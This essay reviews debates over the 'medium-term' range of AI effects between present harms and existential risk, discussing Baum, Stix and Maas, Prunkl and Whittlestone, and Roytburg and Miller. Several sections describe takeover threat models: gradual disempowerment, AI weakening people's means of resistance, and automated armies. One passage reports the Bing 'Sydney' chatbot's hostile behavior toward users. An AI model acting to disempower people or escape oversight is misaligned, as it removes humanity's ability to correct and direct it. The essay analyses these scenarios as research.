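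A short middle range would make the UCLA method hard to use. The project took nine months to turn its May 2018 workshop into a set of papers, and on Christiano's view that could be most of the time left. But Lifland and colleagues assume in their forecast that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The AI Futures Project had explained earlier in the year that it forecasts the fastest technically feasible pace because it finds this more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are. Whether companies or governments choose to slow down is the kind of decision that Parson and colleagues want to study, and it matters more when the forecast is shorter.

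### Whether both camps have reason to care

Baum considers the "medium-term AI hypothesis" that some period between the near and long term is important by both presentist and futurist standards. He defines near-term AI as AI that already exists or that developers clearly know how to build, and long-term AI as AI with at least human-level general intelligence. The alternative to this hypothesis is a "dead zone," a period too uncertain for presentists to study and too unimportant for futurists to care about. Baum reasons from each side's values and did not survey its members, although he thinks their actual reactions matter more in practice.

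Presentists may find that the issues they care about now come up again later. For example, one objection to autonomous weapons is that near-term AI cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians. Medium-term AI might be able to, which would change the argument. Futurists will probably care most about the years just before AGI, because those years influence it most.

The two interests overlap if enough of today's techniques and social issues persist until somebody builds AGI. More usually changes over a longer period. If AGI were 500 years away, presentists would have little interest in the world just before it, and futurists would have little interest in most of the centuries between. But a long wait need not bring much change, because AI might stay much as it is for decades until someone makes the one missing breakthrough.

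By this reasoning, the existential-risk camp should be more interested in the middle range if it is short. If AGI is a year or two away, the whole middle range falls in the period that futurists care about most, and today's companies and laws will largely still be in place. But Baum does not address the possibility that change will speed up, as the forecasters expect. The length of a period is a good guide to how much will stay the same only if change is fairly steady. One year of AI research done by AI could bring more change than the previous ten years.

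Baum looks for continuity in four areas and finds the strongest support for it in governance institutions, which often outlive the conditions that produced them. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council are still the main victors of the Second World War. An international panel on AI founded around 2020 could last until AGI, even if its founders were thinking only of privacy and jobs.

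The evidence is less clear on collective action, the problem of getting rival developers to be careful when each would gain by rushing. Baum thinks governments will probably not give up enough sovereignty for a strong global regime. Private owners can manage a forest by charging for access, but access to software is hard to restrict. Makers of advanced chips could more easily set conditions, because their factories are few and easy to find, but most of the benefit would go to other people. Developers might also organize themselves, but Baum could not tell whether this would work.

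In 2020, Baum left open whether research toward AGI would make money along the way. If it did, companies would have a strong financial reason to continue and to resist regulation, much as tobacco and fossil fuel companies have done. Since then, Anthropic's annualized revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, according to the AI Futures Project. Revenue is not profit, but it is now hard to doubt that systems built on the way to AGI can sell. This strengthens the hypothesis, since the same companies and products now concern both camps.

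Militaries are also some evidence for the hypothesis, because they plan over decades and already pay some attention to AGI. Because militaries dislike weapons that behave unpredictably, Baum thinks they could argue for caution, but only in peacetime. The United States opposed unrestricted submarine warfare in the 1920s and 1930s, then dropped its opposition immediately after the attack on Pearl Harbor. When asked whether American opposition to autonomous weapons would last, Larry Schuette of the Office of Naval Research replied, "Is it December eighth or December sixth?", suggesting that it would depend on whether the country had been attacked.

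Baum chose these areas partly because he knew them, and he left the technology itself to others. All four involve large organizations that tend to last, so they may show more continuity than, say, people's jobs or their ideas about themselves.

### Agreement on policies without agreement on reasons

Stix and Maas think the camps can cooperate without caring about the same period. They borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which people agree on a practical measure without agreeing on the reasons for it. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is an example. Such an agreement makes sense when the underlying dispute looks intractable and the practical problem is urgent.

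Both camps could support the same law against manipulating citizens, for example. The present-harms camp might support it because companies already use personal data to steer people's behavior. The existential-risk camp might fear that one generation could use such tools to fix its values permanently. Stix and Maas see similar room for agreement on military AI, disinformation and the publication of research that others could misuse. They also think a divided field loses influence. A public quarrel among nanotechnologists in 2003 left their field looking hopelessly split, while scientists who opposed missile defenses during the Cold War agreed on concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty that limited those defenses.

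They acknowledge that an agreement may break down when AI changes, because nobody has worked out where it stops applying. It may also cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. Or it may become a vague principle, such as a call for "responsible AI development," that commits nobody to anything.

This approach requires less of each camp than Baum's and could produce results sooner, but it is less useful for the problems that most concern Parson and colleagues. Two groups can agree on a policy for different reasons only if each already has some reason to want it. Policies on disinformation easily meet that condition. Policies on an AI system that coordinates much of an economy might not, if one camp considers such a system too speculative and the other thinks it will not kill anyone.

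## Is the middle range distinct, neglected and consequential?

Both reactions assume that middle-range problems form a group separate from present harms and from extinction. There is some reason to doubt this. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argue in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that the words "near-term" and "long-term" each combine four different things: how advanced the AI is (capabilities), how soon its effects on society appear and how far into the future they reach (impacts), how well people understand a problem (certainty), and how large the problem's effects could be (extremity). Each is a matter of degree, so a problem can be in the middle of one scale and at the end of another.

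Suppose a government uses face recognition and other existing tools to identify the organizers of protests, until after twenty years nobody can organize one. This is a near-term problem in terms of capabilities, because most of the necessary AI already exists, but a long-term one in terms of impacts. It falls somewhere in the middle on certainty, since governments already watch protesters but may never manage to stop them all. It could be near the far end on extremity if it made the government impossible to remove. The city-wide traffic system differs on nearly every count. It needs somewhat better AI, it could arrive within a decade or so, and even a bad one would not threaten civilization. We therefore learn very little about either case just from knowing that it belongs to the middle range.

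The essay also defines one end by how soon AI applications arrive and the other by how extreme the risks are, which makes it hard to say what lies between them. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote its description of the first cluster, "extant or imminently anticipated AI applications," as an example of impacts, and its description of the second, "the existential risks of extreme AI advances," as an example of extremity.

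Prunkl and Whittlestone are still sympathetic to the project. They suspect that dividing problems in two has led researchers to neglect what falls between, and they cite the essay on this point. They also recommend it as a good example of explaining one's priorities, because it states which range the project chose and why. They place most of their own research in a similar area, the medium-to-long-term impacts of near-to-medium-term AI. The protest example falls in this area, which is easier to identify than the essay's middle range because it specifies both how advanced the AI is and how far ahead its effects are.

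Baum thought the essay's definitions reasonable for studying governance, but he raised two objections in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*. One is that near-term AI arguably operates on a large scale already, so the near and medium terms may not differ clearly in scale. There is a fairly good reply, because the essay's criterion is not size alone. A search engine may have a billion users, but one company still decides how it ranks pages. The reply works less well for navigation apps, since each one is near-term by this test but nobody decided their combined effect on traffic. The same technology can therefore count as near-term or medium-term, depending on whether one considers a single app or the combined effect of many.

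### Whether human control marks a boundary

Baum's other objection is that long-term AI need not escape human control. Much of the writing on long-term AI is about how to keep it under control, and that effort might succeed. An AI far more capable than people could then still do what they told it. Such an AI would belong to the middle range under the human-control condition, along with the traffic system, and the range would have no upper limit on capability.

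An opposite difficulty is that people could lose control of their society even if no AI ever disobeyed them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains how. Economies, cultures and states now serve human interests fairly well, partly because people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, but the paper argues that these systems' dependence on people matters more. Labor has received about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, so companies need people as both workers and customers. Governments need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse an order. States that live on oil money instead of taxes need their citizens less and can ignore them more easily.

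AI that could replace people in most of these roles would weaken this dependence everywhere at once. A company that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to competitors that did not, and states would feel similar pressure from their rivals. Measures that protected people in one area could weaken them in another. For example, if a government taxed AI profits to pay everyone an income, citizens would rely on the state for their living, while the state would no longer rely on them for revenue. People might still vote and politicians might still pass laws, but AI systems would recommend, write and explain the laws. Each system could follow "the local specification of its goals" throughout. Kulveit and colleagues would count the result as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have permanently lost the ability to direct its own future.

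In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) describes a more violent route. She contrasts "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligence causes a sudden disaster, with "accumulative" risk, in which smaller harms leave society less and less able to recover, until a further shock destroys it. In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, convincing fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has become routine in democracies as well as dictatorships. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets collapse, riots spread, governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Most of these developments are familiar to the present-harms camp, and none requires a superintelligence.

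Whether processes such as gradual disempowerment belong to the middle range depends on what has to be under human control. If it is each AI system separately, gradual disempowerment could remain in the middle range even when it becomes a catastrophe. If it is society as a whole, the process leaves the middle range at some point, but nobody could say when, because elections and official approvals would continue as before. On either reading, the middle range and existential risk overlap.

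Parson and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They called the range's boundaries "a bit diffuse" and wrote that the extent of human control "may be ambiguous." A vague boundary can still mark a real difference, as dusk does between day and night. The boundary is therefore adequate for choosing a research topic, which is how the essay used it, but it would be a poor way to decide which problems could end in catastrophe. For that purpose, it makes more sense to think of the middle range as a set of processes by which AI changes society, a few of which might end very badly.

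Researchers could also try to measure human control instead of looking for the point where it ends. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labor and capital, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and how much money these systems spend without supervision. A steady rise in all three would be a warning even if every company and government still had a person officially in charge.

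### How neglected it is now

In 2020 Baum knew of only two publications that singled out medium-term AI as a topic deserving attention, both with Parson as lead author, though Baum added that a lot of other work touched on medium-term subjects. He might also have counted Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper, which he cites, since it recommended studying what various sectors could look like in 5 to 10 years. The evidence of neglect therefore mostly showed that few people had named the range, which is a weaker claim than that few were studying the issues within it. The essay itself had pointed to existing work on job losses and autonomous weapons.

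Researchers have since paid much more attention to slow routes to catastrophe. Besides the work of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats gradual loss of control as a separate kind of risk that involves many AI systems and has no single defining event. Much of its proposed remedy comes after deployment and consists of managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people who lose their jobs can still meet their basic needs.

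Interest has also grown among people who expect superintelligence soon. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think AI could speed up research so much that many problems would need attention before even an aligned AI, meaning one with the right goals, could solve them. They therefore reject the view that everything depends on alignment, which holds that humanity loses power forever if alignment fails and that AI solves every other problem if it succeeds. They estimate that the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year and that developers use it about 10 times more efficiently each year, so the number of AI "researchers" could grow 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. Once AI research effort matched human effort, a century of technological progress would probably take less than ten years, even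 though some experiments can't be hurried.

Their list of resulting problems includes several that a perfectly obedient AI would make worse. A dictator with an automated army would no longer need human supporters, who can desert. A company or country with a temporary lead could claim resources in space and make its advantage permanent. Superintelligent advisers might help with some of these problems, but others would arise before those advisers existed. Rivals are also more likely to agree to share power while none of them knows who will win.

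By the essay's test, most of these problems belong to the middle range as long as people control the AI. Still, most people would hardly call a decade that contains a century of progress "medium-term." MacAskill and Moorhouse also base the urgency of their list on the expected explosion in research, so anyone who doubts the explosion has less reason to hurry. Their paper offers little help with how a city should choose the objective of its traffic system. Neglect has eased most for the parts of the middle range that could lead to catastrophe or permanent tyranny.

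Governments have taken some interest too. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence for policymakers, covers "systemic risks" alongside malicious use and malfunctions, according to *International AI safety report 2026* from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The systemic risks include effects on labor markets and on people's ability to think and act for themselves. The UCLA essay discussed both subjects in some form, though much of the evidence in the 2026 report is about effects that have already begun.

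The best figures on the two camps come from a study of co-authorship, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025). Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 about AI safety or AI ethics, which correspond roughly to the two camps. Of these, 44.6% contained only safety keywords, 45.9% contained only ethics keywords and 9.5% contained both. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group.

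The separation is real, but some of the numbers make it look greater than it is. Roytburg and Miller stress that contact between the two groups depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the groups. When they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration would exist in this network even without a divide between safety and ethics. Also, 51.0% of the authors in their data with two or more papers had used keywords from both fields.

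These results support the essay's claim that there are two clusters, but they don't show how empty the middle is. A paper with both kinds of keywords might test a current chatbot for bias and dangerous answers, which is near-term work, while one with only safety keywords might be about AI and the concentration of political power. The twelve conferences are mainly for computer scientists, so the sample also leaves out the law reviews and policy journals where much middle-range work would appear. Closer collaboration would not necessarily fill the gap. One of Roytburg and Miller's proposals is a shared test of whether a model treats groups fairly and resists attempts to get around its safeguards, and both camps could work on that without looking beyond present systems.

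### Evidence of large effects

The essay predicted that AI would take over parts of government decision-making, and few government decisions matter more than whether to go to war. *Computer says, “war”?* (2026) considers how existing AI systems could influence that choice. It describes changes that are already visible "in nascent form" and explicitly sets aside the singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI escapes human control. A human leader might still give the order, but doing so means less if the leader has no time to question the machine's recommendation.

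MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem of time with the Cuban missile crisis. If events had moved ten times as fast, President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, believed that even a 24-hour limit would have led to a much riskier decision. The 2026 safety report also raises what Computer Weekly describes as "automation bias," the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A hurried leader who approved whatever the system proposed would still formally satisfy the human-control condition.

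The possible harm here is as great as any in the middle range. But early signs that states are changing how they make decisions are not evidence that AI has caused a war, and they are little help in estimating how likely one is. The existential-risk camp would also have its own reasons to care about a nuclear war.

The essay also predicted that AI would give people stronger means of influencing one another. In an experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, short conversations with GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, reduced people's confidence in various conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. They also put spending on propaganda at perhaps $10 billion a year and spending on digital advertising at hundreds of billions. Those sums explain why many people would pay for persuasive AI, but they don't show whether it persuades anyone.

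In that experiment AI moved people toward the truth, which is consistent with the essay not assuming that such influence would be harmful. The experiment doesn't show whether AI would be as effective at arguing for falsehoods, or whether many private conversations would change an election result. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider that people might protect themselves by becoming more stubborn, and might then ignore good advice from AI along with the propaganda.

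"Sydney," a chatbot personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023, is a small example of an outcome that nobody chose. It was emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile. Users shared their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the resulting text became training data for later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, would behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. They see Sydney as an early case of a cultural pattern that spreads partly because machines can easily reproduce it. Sydney did little harm, and companies now usually adjust their public models to prevent such behavior.

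Changes in employment also emerge from many separate decisions, and they affect far more people. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarizes evidence that demand has fallen for work that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, and risen for some related skills, such as machine-learning programming. Newer research found no significant effect on total employment so far, although junior software engineers and customer service agents may be worse off. Losing translation work and being jailed because of a faulty risk score are both real harms, and these findings don't show that the first kind of problem is more important than the second.

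Gradual disempowerment would be a much stronger reason to put the middle range first, because the loss would be permanent and would affect everyone. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh imagine a society that slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, as each change reinforces the others. History has many examples of people who organized against a technology or changed how others used it.

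The criticism is a little unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They answer that AI would weaken the institutions people would need to do so, and that those who held out would lose to those who did not. Kasirzadeh mentions citizens who resist surveillance and governments that respond with more of it. But neither paper shows that resistance would fail, only that it could.

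Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that many civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Her argument depends on two claims, that a collapse could become global and that nobody could recover from it. Interconnection is a good reason to believe the first but a weaker reason to believe the second.

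Jedlička expects more conflict and more sudden turns. He uses the term "social singularity" for an abrupt social change that people bring about because they expect AI to reach some threshold, whether or not it ever does. Similarly, in a bank run, a sound bank fails because customers who expect it to fail withdraw their money. If Jedlička is right, some of the largest upheavals of the middle range could come from beliefs about AI, well before it can do what people hope or fear. He offers his historical comparisons mainly as aids to thinking and does not estimate how likely such an upheaval is.
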